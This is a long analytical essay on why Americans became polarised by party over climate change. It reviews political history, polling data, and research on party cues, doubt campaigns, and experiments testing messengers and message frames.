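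George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. In 2002 the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans on how to oppose climate measures without offending voters, and recommended stressing that the science was unsettled. Al Gore, who had lost the 2000 election to Bush, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in May 2006 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007.

Some prominent Republicans were still willing to work with Democrats on the issue. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, had a plan to limit emissions. In April that year, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, sat on a sofa beside Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in a television advertisement that called for action on climate change. The advertisement was an attempt at bipartisan ownership, but a campaign group founded by Al Gore paid for it. Gingrich disowned it when he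 ran for president in 2011, calling it one of the dumbest things he had done.

In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. Only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never held a vote. A year later Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary by more than two to one. He had voted against the bill, but he accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax offset by cuts to payroll taxes. He had also supported the 2008 bank rescue, which many conservatives hated, so climate change was not the only reason he lost.

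Other Republicans still saw a political risk in accepting climate science. In Michigan State University's *Democrats and Republicans increasingly divided over global warming* (2011), the sociologist Aaron McCright said climate denial had become "something of a litmus test for Republican candidates". When Mitt Romney accepted the basic science at a town hall in New Hampshire, critics told him this was political suicide. He won the nomination in 2012, but he ran on a platform that mentioned climate change only in criticizing Barack Obama for talking about it too much.

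### What the polls show

Gallup has asked Americans some of the same questions about global warming for decades, so its polls give the clearest record of the partisan gap. Guber reports the party figures for 1998 and 2008. *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014), by the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank that criticises conventional environmentalism, compares the polls before and after Gore's film. Discover's *U.S. Public on Global Warming* gives the gaps for 2011, and Gallup's *Republican Skepticism Toward Global Warming Eases* (2013) gives the one for 2013.

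| Partisan gap in Gallup polls (points) | Effects have already begun | Human activity is the main cause | Worry a great deal or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | –1 | | |
| 2001 | | 20 | |
| 2006 (before Gore's film) | | 36 | 24 |
| 2008 | 35 | 41 | 35 |
| 2011 | | 35 | 40 |
| 2013 | | | 35 |
| 2026 | 54 | 62 | |

Democrats account for most of the early change. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought the effects of climate change had begun rose by 30 points, to 76%, while the share of Republicans fell by only 6, to 41%. Republicans moved more after 2008, dropping to 28% by 2026, while Democrats rose slightly to 82%. A Republican backlash, whatever its cause, therefore explains only a small part of the gap that opened on this question before 2008.

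Gallup interviews different people each year, so its polls don't track whether individuals change their minds about the climate. Some Republicans who accepted climate science may have left the party, as some voters did over abortion, and that alone would widen the gap between the parties.

Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. Gallup asks whether human activity or natural changes are the main cause of warming, and 64% chose human activity in 2026. Only 48% did in a Pew survey that offered further options, including "no solid evidence" of warming and "not sure" (NCSE, *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, 2026). *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021) notes that most Republicans in large surveys from 2014 and 2016 agreed that humans were causing climate change. Republicans and Democrats agreed more when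 the question included the Environmental Protection Agency's explanation of "climate change". Without an explanation, some people may answer mainly to show which side they are on.

The parties are also far apart on what the government should do. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change. The gap on that question has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked it in 2018. Republicans are divided by age, though, with 48% of those under 30 saying the government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Among all Republicans, 54% wanted the country to take part in international climate efforts.

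The gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change has been wider among people who know more about it. In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, McCright and Dunlap (2011) analysed ten Gallup polls taken between 2001 and 2010. Democrats who were better educated, or who said they understood the issue, were more concerned than other Democrats. Among Republicans, education and self-reported understanding had a weaker effect or went with less concern. Guber found that Democrats and Republicans divided on the issue only as they became familiar with it. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when party leaders disagree.

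### Politicians displace scientists in the news

Voters can pick up a party's position on climate change only if they come across politicians when they read about it, and over time they did so more often. Sedona Chinn, Sol Hart and Stuart Soroka searched 11 American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, for articles on climate change published between 1985 and 2017. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020) reports that they found about 62,000 and counted how often each mentioned scientists, Democrats and Republicans. Scientists were mentioned more often than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but politicians overtook them in the 2000s.

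The researchers also compared the words that surrounded mentions of each party. The two vocabularies became easier to tell apart over the three decades, which suggests that the parties increasingly talked about climate change in different ways. Neither measure shows what readers concluded from the articles.

Politicians became more common in climate coverage partly because they became more common in the news generally. In the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula observe that politicians appeared in about a third of all news stories in the late 1970s and two-thirds by 2016. In climate coverage, their share rose from about a quarter around the time of Kyoto to more than half in 2014. Coverage of any technical risk in those years would have featured more politicians than coverage of the ozone layer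 did in the 1980s.

### Did Democrats drive Republicans away?

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became sceptical of climate science more by reacting against cues from Democratic politicians than by following cues from their own party. On their account, Democratic politicians spoke up for climate science so often that accepting it came to look like a Democratic position.

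To test this, Merkley and Stecula compared public opinion with news coverage over many years. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an index of climate scepticism, with quarterly values from 2001 to 2014 and yearly values from 1986 to 2014. Because pollsters word their questions differently, researchers usually build such an index from changes in the answers to each repeated question. Merkley and Stecula then used software to code news stories for messages from each party and for other possible influences on scepticism.

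From the 1990s on, 90% to 100% of Democratic messages in news coverage endorsed either climate science or action to limit warming, and at times Democrats featured in more than half of all climate stories. Republican politicians appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in fewer than 10% of stories, and they disagreed with each other. Under 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency, while over 40% rejected either the science or policies to reduce emissions during Obama's second term. A Republican who followed the news would have known Democrats' views on climate change much better than those of Republican leaders.

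Merkley and Stecula found that Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages became more common. A standard way to check such a sequence is to predict scepticism in each quarter from its own past values, then see whether adding past news coverage improves the prediction. If it does, that counts against the idea that Democrats were only responding to scepticism that had already grown.

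However, one change can precede another without causing it, because a third factor may drive both, as when low pressure makes a barometer fall before a storm. The 2009 cap-and-trade bill could have been such a factor, since it put Democrats in the news and gave industry groups, talk radio and the conservative Tea Party movement a reason to campaign. A deep recession and Obama's election came within the same few years. Fourteen years of quarterly data provide only 56 observations, too few to separate several causes that rise and fall together.

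Time-series analysis is also poor at detecting steady influences. If a think tank had released the same amount of sceptical material every quarter from 2001 to 2014, the material might have kept scepticism high throughout. The analysis would still give it little weight, because a constant output could not explain why scepticism changed from quarter to quarter.

Counting mentions can also misidentify the messenger. In 2007 Gore featured in more than half of Fox News Channel's stories about climate change, but many viewers may have heard about him from a conservative presenter who was making fun of him. A count of Democratic names would then partly measure commentary by Fox presenters.

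Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment to get better evidence of causation. They recruited 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them party cues about climate science. Seeing Democratic politicians endorse the science made Republicans express more sceptical views, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted. But the experiment took place long after the parties had split. Republicans may have learned to react this way after the split, so the result does not show that Democratic messages had the same effect in 1997 or 2006.

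### The organised campaign to spread doubt

Merkley and Stecula were arguing against a better-known explanation from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The book follows a small group of physicists who worked with conservative think tanks to dispute the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and finally global warming. In each case they exaggerated scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and journalists helped them by giving both sides similar space. Documents from the period leave little doubt that the campaign existed, but how much it changed public opinion is harder to establish.

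The sociologist Justin Farrell examined the campaign's output in two papers published in 2016. He collected more than 40,000 texts that 164 organisations opposed to climate action produced between 1993 and 2013. Groups with corporate donors were more likely to produce polarising material. Groups with ties to ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations, two of the main funders, also used language closer to that of news coverage than other groups did. This suggests that funding helped their arguments spread, but similar wording doesn't prove that journalists took ideas from them.

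Merkley and Stecula doubt that much of this material reached voters directly. In the news they studied, people and groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25% of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of Kyoto. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Merkley and Stecula also criticize earlier studies for treating opposition to a particular policy as denial of the science.

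These figures seriously weaken the claim that newspapers misled the public by giving deniers equal time. They do less to weaken the claim that organised efforts to spread doubt influenced Republican politicians, which Merkley and Stecula themselves accept as possible. A campaign aimed at a few hundred members of Congress could succeed without appearing in many news stories. Influence through politicians also fits Zaller's later view of how parties choose their positions. Conservative groups were organising against climate treaties in the early 1990s, when ordinary Republicans and Democrats still held similar beliefs about warming.

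### Cues from the respondent's own party

Other researchers put more weight on what conservatives heard from their own side. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared conservatives' views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed more political news doubted climate change more, but their views on evolution did not vary with how much news they followed. If a general distrust of science explained both doubts, news should have mattered equally for each. Comparisons over time and between countries, along with an experiment, also showed that opinion on warming varied with political leaders' messages.

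Tesler's comparison is good evidence that conservatives learned from politics to doubt climate change. It is weaker evidence of whose messages they learned it from, because conservatives who follow politics closely hear more from both Democrats and Republicans.

In a 2012 paper, Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins used 74 surveys to track the American public's overall concern about climate change each quarter from 2002 to 2010. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements supporting action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. The state of the economy also affected concern, but extreme weather did not. In 2017, Carmichael and Brulle extended the analysis to 2013 and found that politicians influence concern partly by generating news coverage.

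Carmichael and Brulle's finding that Democratic statements raise concern is compatible with the finding that they also drive Republicans away, because Carmichael and Brulle measured the national average. If a speech raises concern by six points among Democrats and lowers it by two among Republicans, average concern rises in a population split evenly between them, and so does the partisan gap.

Van Boven and Sherman reviewed experiments that compare the two kinds of cue more directly. In one, people considered a real proposal for a carbon tax in Washington state, which had supporters and opponents in both parties. Some learned that Democrats backed it and Republicans opposed it, while others learned the reverse. The partisan gap was larger in the first group. The researchers also asked people to guess what ordinary Democrats and Republicans would think of the policy. Guesses about their own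 party predicted people's support better than guesses about the other party. The researchers did not randomly assign these guesses, so this last finding is only a correlation.

The experiments also suggest why it is so difficult to tell whether voters are following their own party or reacting against the other. People tend to assume that the parties disagree, so when they hear that Democrats support a climate policy, they infer that Republicans oppose it, even if no Republican has said anything. Republican voters can then follow a position that they only assume their party holds. This would explain how they became more sceptical during years when their own leaders were rarely in the news and often vague.

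The change in support for the Green New Deal, a package of climate and jobs policies, fits either explanation. In 2018 its policies had support in both parties. Republican opposition grew, most of all among Fox News viewers, as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other prominent Democrats began to champion it publicly. Those viewers may have been reacting against Ocasio-Cortez or agreeing with the presenters who criticised her.

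### Dislike of the remedy

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in 2014 that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. They called this "solution aversion". In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a regulatory solution, such as a carbon tax, while others read about a free-market one, such as new green technology.

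Among Republicans, 55% of those who read about the free-market solution accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The proposed solution should make no difference to a temperature forecast, and Democrats' answers did not depend on it. Campbell and Kay found a similar reaction among people who favoured gun control, who played down how common violent burglaries were when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

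Dan Kahan and his colleagues found something similar with climate science. People who read an article proposing limits on carbon emissions were more polarised about the science than those who read an unrelated article. The parties were closer together among people who read an article about geoengineering to cool the planet.

A difference of 33 points is very large for a survey experiment, but solution aversion cannot explain the timing on its own. Republicans already disliked regulation in 1998, when they were as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. The change came from politicians attaching the science to particular proposals, above all the Kyoto Protocol and the cap-and-trade bill. Solution aversion may matter more for explaining why conservative organisations and politicians took up climate scepticism, since they were the ones following those proposals closely. People who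 dislike a solution also do not always deny the problem. Donald Hodel disliked the ozone treaty as much as any Republican disliked Kyoto, but he accepted that ozone loss would cause cancer and recommended hats as protection.

### Gore as cause and symbol

Critics blame Al Gore for the divide more often than any other individual. In 2007 he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports and nearly one in five newspaper stories on climate change. Around the time his film *An Inconvenient Truth* was released, Gallup found that 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him, which made him poorly suited to persuading them.

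Researchers have argued publicly about Gore's influence. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate opinion at Yale, said that the film moved many people but that its audience leaned towards educated liberal Democrats. He thought it put off at least as many others, who had disliked Gore for years. Writers at the Breakthrough Institute also blamed the film in a newspaper article. By the institute's account, Brulle and McCright replied that "no reputable researcher" would say Gore had contributed to partisanship on climate. The institute was defending its own writers when it reported this, and neither side was neutral.

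Gallup's polls support a middle position. The gap on worry grew by 11 points in the two years after the film, a fast rise that fits Leiserowitz's description. The gap on human causation grew by 5 points, or 2.5 a year, slightly slower than its growth of about 3 points a year between 2001 and 2006. Pew's two measures each widened by 5 points from 2006 to 2008. None of these comparisons isolates the film's effect, because news coverage of the climate surged and a presidential campaign began in the same period.

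Evidence from later years and other countries makes Gore seem less important. By 2026 the partisan gap over whether humans are causing climate change was 21 points wider than in 2008, although he had long since stopped dominating the news. A 2015 Pew survey of 40 countries also found left and right divided over climate change in Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain, where Gore never ran for office. Several of those countries have large fossil fuel industries and conservative parties wary of regulation, which points to causes other than Gore.

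Gore probably sped up a division that had begun before his film, and then became its symbol. During a snowstorm in 2010, Inhofe's family built an igloo in Washington and named it "Al Gore's New Home". If Gore had stayed silent, some other Democrat would have become the public face of the 2009 bill, and Republicans would probably have reacted in much the same way, if less strongly. The disappearance of Republican advocates probably mattered more. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counted 182 members of the Congress elected in 2014 who had denied global warming or questioned whether humans caused it. All of them were Republicans, and the party's voters had few Republican leaders left who would tell them otherwise.

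## Tests of frames and messengers on climate change

Researchers can simulate the missing Republican advocates of climate science by attributing one message to different people in an experiment and checking whether Republicans believe it more when it seems to come from another Republican. Other experiments change the frame, presenting climate change as a threat to national security, for example, or as the contamination of something pure. Early studies of both kinds had promising results, but larger ones, which have mostly tested frames, found small effects.

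### One appeal, four messengers

Bolsen and colleagues recruited 1,850 Americans through Mechanical Turk in July 2018 and showed each of them a short appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. Half read an environmental version about coastal floods, droughts and wildfires. The others read a national security version, which warned that migration and conflict over land or water could lead to war. The appeal was attributed to military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, climate scientists or, in the baseline version, "some groups". About 185 people read each of the ten versions.

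The table shows how naming a messenger changed the average answer to the security version. An asterisk marks a one-tailed p-value below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in that direction less than one time in 20.

| Change from the baseline, security frame | Climate threatens national security (1–5) | Support for clean-energy laws (1–7) | Climate change is happening (1–7) | Climate change is a hoax (1–7) |
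|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military leaders | +0.23* | +0.09 | –0.13 | –0.10 |
| Republican leaders | –0.02 | +0.25 | +0.11 | –0.42* |
| Democratic leaders | –0.17 | –0.09 | –0.31* | –0.03 |
| Climate scientists | –0.04 | –0.31* | –0.41* | +0.18 |

Military leaders made people take the security threat more seriously, even with the environmental version of the message (+0.35), but did not clearly change support for clean-energy laws or belief that the climate is changing. Republican leaders did not change how seriously people took the security threat. They mainly reduced suspicion, making people less likely to call climate change a hoax or to think that politics drives climate research.

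Climate scientists did worst with the security version. Besides the drops in the table, naming them as its source lowered the perceived threat to the environment by 0.25 points. (Bolsen and colleagues say in their discussion that the perceived security threat also fell, but their estimates show almost no change.) Naming scientists made almost no difference with the environmental version, although the researchers had expected them to be persuasive there. Scientists may have done worse with the security version because people wondered why a climate scientist was talking about war, but the experiment did not test this.

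Democrats hardly responded to any messenger, because most already gave answers near the top of the scales. Republicans' answers started lower. When Republican leaders delivered the environmental version, Republicans' perceived environmental threat rose by 0.50 points out of a possible four, and their support for clean-energy laws rose by 0.51 out of a possible six. When Democratic leaders delivered the same message, Republicans' belief that climate change is a hoax rose by 0.60. But Republicans did not consistently react against Democratic leaders. When those leaders delivered the security version, Republicans became less inclined to see political motives behind the research.

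These numbers are uncertain, partly because only about 55 Republicans read each version. In the full sample, the researchers made 56 comparisons, of which 17 had a one-tailed p-value of 0.10 or less. Since they tested each effect in whichever direction it pointed, chance alone would produce about 11 such results. The overall ranking, with Republicans and generals ahead of Democrats and scientists, is more reliable than any single figure.

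### Republicans who correct Republicans

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested messengers in a setting closer to a real political argument. They asked 1,338 people, also from Mechanical Turk, to read an article in which the Republican senator Jim Inhofe called climate science unsettled. Some participants read only his claim. Others also read a nearly identically worded correction about the scientific consensus from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

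Benegal and Scruggs reported in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that the Republican correction worked best among both Republicans and independents. It raised their rating of how serious climate change is by up to 15% more than the scientists' correction did. Even Democrats agreed more with climate science when the correction came from a Republican rather than a Democrat. Benegal and Scruggs link this to Adam Berinsky's finding that Republicans were unusually good at countering the rumour that Obama's health reform would create "death panels".

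An earlier pilot with about 970 people shows the size of the effect by party more clearly. Republicans who read only the denial rated their belief in climate change at 6.4 out of 10 on average. The average was 6.5 among those who also read a correction from Democrats, 7.2 with one from scientists and 7.6 with one from Republicans. Democrats stayed close to 8.8 throughout, so the Republican correction cut the gap between the parties from 2.3 points to 1.3. Each group had only 46 to 64 Republicans, which is enough to distinguish the effect of Republican messengers from that of Democratic ones, but not from that of scientists.

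These results fit the idea that a statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest, but a real campaign could not count on people reading a correction right after the denial.

### A month of advertisements

Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues at Yale tested the approach on social media rather than in a survey. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, they chose two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta, and randomly assigned postal codes to receive online video advertisements or none. The advertisements ran on Facebook, YouTube and other sites from 19 July to 20 August 2019, and reached people in the postal codes that received them about seven times on average.

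The videos featured four messengers whom Republicans might trust. Katharine Hayhoe is a climate scientist and an evangelical Christian. Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, talked about military bases at risk from rising seas. Bob Inglis was a former Republican congressman who had lost his primary in 2010, and Jerry Taylor ran a centrist think tank. After the campaign, the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in the areas where it had run.

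| Share who agreed | Republicans, no videos | Republicans, videos | Democrats, no videos | Democrats, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | | |

These are large effects for advertising, but the survey included only 540 Republicans. If about half of them were in each group, the margin of error on each Republican difference is 7 or 8 points. The 16-point rise on future generations is well outside that margin, but the 7-point rise on whether warming is happening is not. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because randomising by postal code leaves neighbours in the same group.

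The campaign was designed to persuade Republicans, but Democrats moved nearly as far on the two questions that have figures for both parties. On whether warming is happening, the partisan gap was 54 points without the videos and 53 with them. On whether humans are causing it, the gap was 57 points without them and 56 with them. Goldberg and colleagues attribute the overall result mainly to Republicans, and the changes among Democrats may be due to chance. Taken at face value, though, the figures show acceptance rising in both parties and the gap between them barely narrowing.

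The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the messengers from those of their frames. General Keys talked about security, and Inglis argued that climate solutions need not mean bigger government, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). Inglis's argument addresses the dislike of regulation behind solution aversion. A stranger reading the same scripts might have done as well or much worse.

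Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*. They trained a model to predict each person's reaction from 11 personal characteristics. In the tenth of the sample with the worst predicted reactions, belief that warming is happening was 45 points lower in the advertising areas, while in the tenth with the best it was 64 points higher. The first group tended to be white and middle-aged, and the second younger and non-white.

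Differences of that size are hard to believe, and the method probably inflated them. Harinen and colleagues built each simulated sample by drawing people from the original data with replacement, so the same person could appear several times, and only then split it into training and test sets. On average, more than half the people in the test set would also have been in the training set. Their simpler regressions show much smaller differences. Among white respondents the videos had an average effect of about –1 point, which is effectively zero, and the negative estimates for people aged 45 to 64 were small enough to be chance. The regressions do suggest that younger and non-white people accounted for much of the campaign's success.

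### Frames built on conservative values

Campaigners cannot always find a suitable general, so a frame that worked for any messenger would be more practical. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed one in 2013, after finding that environmental messages mostly focus on harm and care, moral concerns that matter especially to liberals. In one experiment, some people read about the harm humans do to nature, while others read about pollution as contamination, with pictures such as a person drinking dirty water. The second version appealed to purity, a concern that matters more to conservatives. Among its readers, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes nearly disappeared.

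This technique is called *moral reframing*, and later studies extended it to other values. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 experiment by Christopher Wolsko and colleagues as the main precedent for a broader version. The experiment combined purity with loyalty and respect for authority, and presented environmental protection as patriotic. Conservatives' attitudes to the environment became more favourable, while liberals' attitudes did not change.

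Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath got more discouraging results in 2016. They gave Americans different reasons to support cuts in emissions, including economic and health benefits, and found that none increased support beyond the usual argument about climate risks. Their paper's title calls simple reframing "unlikely to boost public support". Extra benefits are a different kind of frame from moral purity, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But many campaigns have relied on the benefits they tested.

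Framing climate change as a national security issue has sometimes backfired, even though the frame seems suited to conservatives. In 2012, Teresa Myers and colleagues compared security, environmental and public health frames. The health frame made people more hopeful, but the security frame made people who already doubted or dismissed climate change angrier. Myers and colleagues suspected that these people resented the unnamed researchers for bringing national security into the subject. Partly for that reason, Bolsen and colleagues attributed the same frame to generals.

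The unattributed versions in the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues gave similar results. Republicans who read the security version rated the threat to national security at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 among those who read the environmental version. They were also more inclined to call climate change a hoax, at 4.1 out of 7 compared with 3.5. Both differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the security framing alone persuaded Republicans. When military leaders delivered the security version, Republicans' rating of the threat rose by 0.47.

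Rewriting a message sometimes helps mainly with people who already agree with it. In one test in *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, a study of a 2024 warning by climate scientists, a version that stressed what people could do strengthened Democrats' intentions to act but had no significant effect on Republicans.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Many Americans underestimate how strongly climate scientists agree, so a popular message tells people what share of these scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change, usually given as 97% or more. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues call perceived agreement a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn about the consensus become more convinced that humans are warming the planet, which makes them more supportive of action.

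Telling people that scientists agree about climate change improves their estimate of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports results from 10,527 people recruited online. The message corrected misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 68% of those who had not seen it. It strengthened beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to pass 52% to 54%, and did not directly raise support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. The message worked better for people on the right and for those who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they knew less about the consensus beforehand.

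Consensus messages may also improve people's opinion of the scientists themselves. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans, attributes up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief to a better impression of scientists' credibility, especially their skill. Consensus messages could therefore help climate scientists, who did poorly as messengers in the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, although people may find a scientist more credible on the causes of warming than on war.

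Earlier studies conflict over whether consensus messages persuade people to accept the science, according to Chinn and Hart (2021) in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*. They tested whether asking sceptics for their views beforehand changes the messages' effect. Face-to-face tests are rare, but *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports one in which research assistants read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps. Hearing the script could change beliefs in this setting too, though the sample was far too small to show how the effect differs by party.

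### What happens when opponents answer

Most of these experiments show people one side of an argument. In 2016, Aaron McCright and colleagues tested frames alongside an opposing message. They presented climate action as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty to care for the Earth, or a benefit to public health, and gave some people a second message denying that humans were changing the climate. The four frames had little or no effect on beliefs, but the denial message reduced belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, most of all among conservatives.

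A counter-message does not have to deny the science. For *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus*, Bolsen and Druckman ran a survey experiment in July 2014 with 1,329 people from a nationally representative sample. Some read that a report by 300 scientists had found climate change to be "primarily due to human activities". Others read the same finding after a passage saying that politics influences scientific work and that advocates pick the evidence they like.

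On its own, the report made people more likely to say that scientists agreed. When the passage about politics came before it, this effect disappeared in the sample as a whole. Bolsen and Druckman warned some people in advance that they would meet such claims and corrected the claims afterwards for others, but neither remedy restored the effect.

Among less knowledgeable people, the plain report increased belief in human-caused climate change in both parties, as Zaller's model predicts. Knowledgeable Republicans were harder to persuade. Among knowledgeable Democrats, the report strengthened belief even when it came with the passage about politics. A campaign against the science could therefore widen the partisan gap without changing any committed Democrats' minds, by blocking a message that would otherwise have persuaded some Republicans.

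### Tournaments with tens of thousands of people

Small experiments are hard to compare because they use different audiences, questions and samples. In a *megastudy*, researchers test many messages or exercises at once on the same outcomes. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked experts to submit ideas and tested 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature instead.

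The best results were small on most outcomes:

- Describing climate disasters close to home raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.
- Writing a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points.
- Gloomy facts about climate damage raised willingness to share a climate message on social media by 12.1 percentage points, but reduced policy support among people with low to moderate belief.
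- Nothing increased the number of trees people earned for a charity by doing a dull task on screen, and several exercises reduced it.

The tree-planting result may partly reflect fatigue, since the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other exercises appeared to increase planting, including the consensus message and the moral frame. Belief in climate change already averaged 86 out of 100, so for most people it had little room to rise. Sceptics had plenty of room, and some exercises did raise their belief, but most exercises had little effect on their support for policies.

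Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues split the data from 60 of the countries by ideology. Three of the 11 approaches raised both belief and policy support among liberals and conservatives: the letter to a child, the letter from one's future self, and examples of successful collective action, including the recovery of the ozone layer. The moral frame was not among them, although it was designed with conservatives in mind. None of the 11 significantly increased conservatives' tree planting. Conservatives in the control group had earned as many trees as liberals, about five each, despite believing less in climate change.

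Moral reframing has done better since. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to increase climate advocacy, such as political action and donations, among Americans. An appeal to keep America's landscapes pure, which Feinberg and Willer helped to write, was among the more effective messages, including with Republicans. A message about American scenery and national pride may be less persuasive in translation, which could explain why the global test was less favourable. A similar approach failed in a 2025 American study, cited in the plan for *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, where messages tailored to conservatives did not increase their trust in scientists.

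*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment that used ordinary journalism rather than specially written messages. Each of 935 climate sceptics read a newspaper article, and most read one of 60 about climate change. The climate articles raised sceptics' sense of urgency by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that also covered policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07, so most of the change was in what people believed.

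### How long the effects last

Few of these experiments can show whether anyone was still persuaded a week later. Goldberg and colleagues surveyed people after a month of advertising but did not track how long the effect lasted once the videos stopped. In their messenger experiments, both Bolsen and colleagues and Benegal and Scruggs questioned participants within minutes of presenting the message.

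In one of the better tests, published in 2022, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood interviewed the same Americans several times. Reading news coverage of climate science made both Republicans' and Democrats' beliefs more accurate. The improvement faded by later interviews, and opinion articles that questioned the science could undo it, but more science coverage helped to restore it. This suggests that a single article reminds people of a fact only briefly, so a campaign has to keep repeating it.

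Research on misinformation also suggests that a message's effect depends on memory. *Inoculation* warns people about a misleading argument before they meet it, as Bolsen and Druckman's unsuccessful warning did. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, people read a false claim about the climate consensus either immediately, 10 days or 30 days after an inoculation message. Some also saw the message again on day 10 as a booster. Across the paper's experiments, boosters that strengthened people's memory of the message made the protection last longer.

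The effects of messengers might last longer than those of frames for a different reason. Someone who learns that a Republican senator accepts climate science has learned a fact about the party, and may remember it after forgetting the argument. No experiment described here tested this.

### Comparing frames with messengers

The messenger effects look bigger than those in the 63-country tournament when all are converted to a percentage of the available range. In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, Republican leaders moved Republicans' views by 8% to 16% on the outcomes that responded most. In the pilot by Benegal and Scruggs, the Republican correction moved Republicans' views by 13%. The best approaches in the tournament moved belief and policy support by less than 3%.

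The comparison is biased in favor of messengers, however. With about 55 Republicans per version, Bolsen and colleagues could detect a significant change in perceived environmental threat, even by a lenient test, only if it exceeded roughly 8% of the range. They would have missed an effect as small as the tournament's best, and the effects they did find significant are probably overestimates. Vlasceanu and colleagues had about 5,000 people in each group, so they could measure small effects accurately. They also averaged over people who mostly believed in climate change already, whereas the messenger figures are for Republicans alone.

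Experiments that vary both the frame and the messenger compare the two more fairly, but few exist. The solar geoengineering study described earlier found that partisanship mattered more than framing. Brown's undergraduate thesis, *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief* (2020), tested every combination of two kinds of messenger and three themes on climate sceptics. People with practical experience persuaded them more than academics or scientists did, but whether the message concerned immigration, national security or climate science made no significant difference. A student project is weak evidence on its own, but its result agrees with those of the other studies.

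Messengers therefore probably influence Republicans more than frames do, though the difference is likely smaller than the early experiments suggest. The evidence on frames is more precise and mostly shows small gains. Frames and messengers also interact. A security frame may annoy sceptics when it has no named source, but it appears to work better when it comes from a general.

### Why few elected Republicans volunteer

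Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republican politicians may be the most persuasive messengers partly because so few of them endorse climate science. A Republican who does so attracts attention because the endorsement is unusual and risky, and they give Inglis's primary defeat as an example of the risk.

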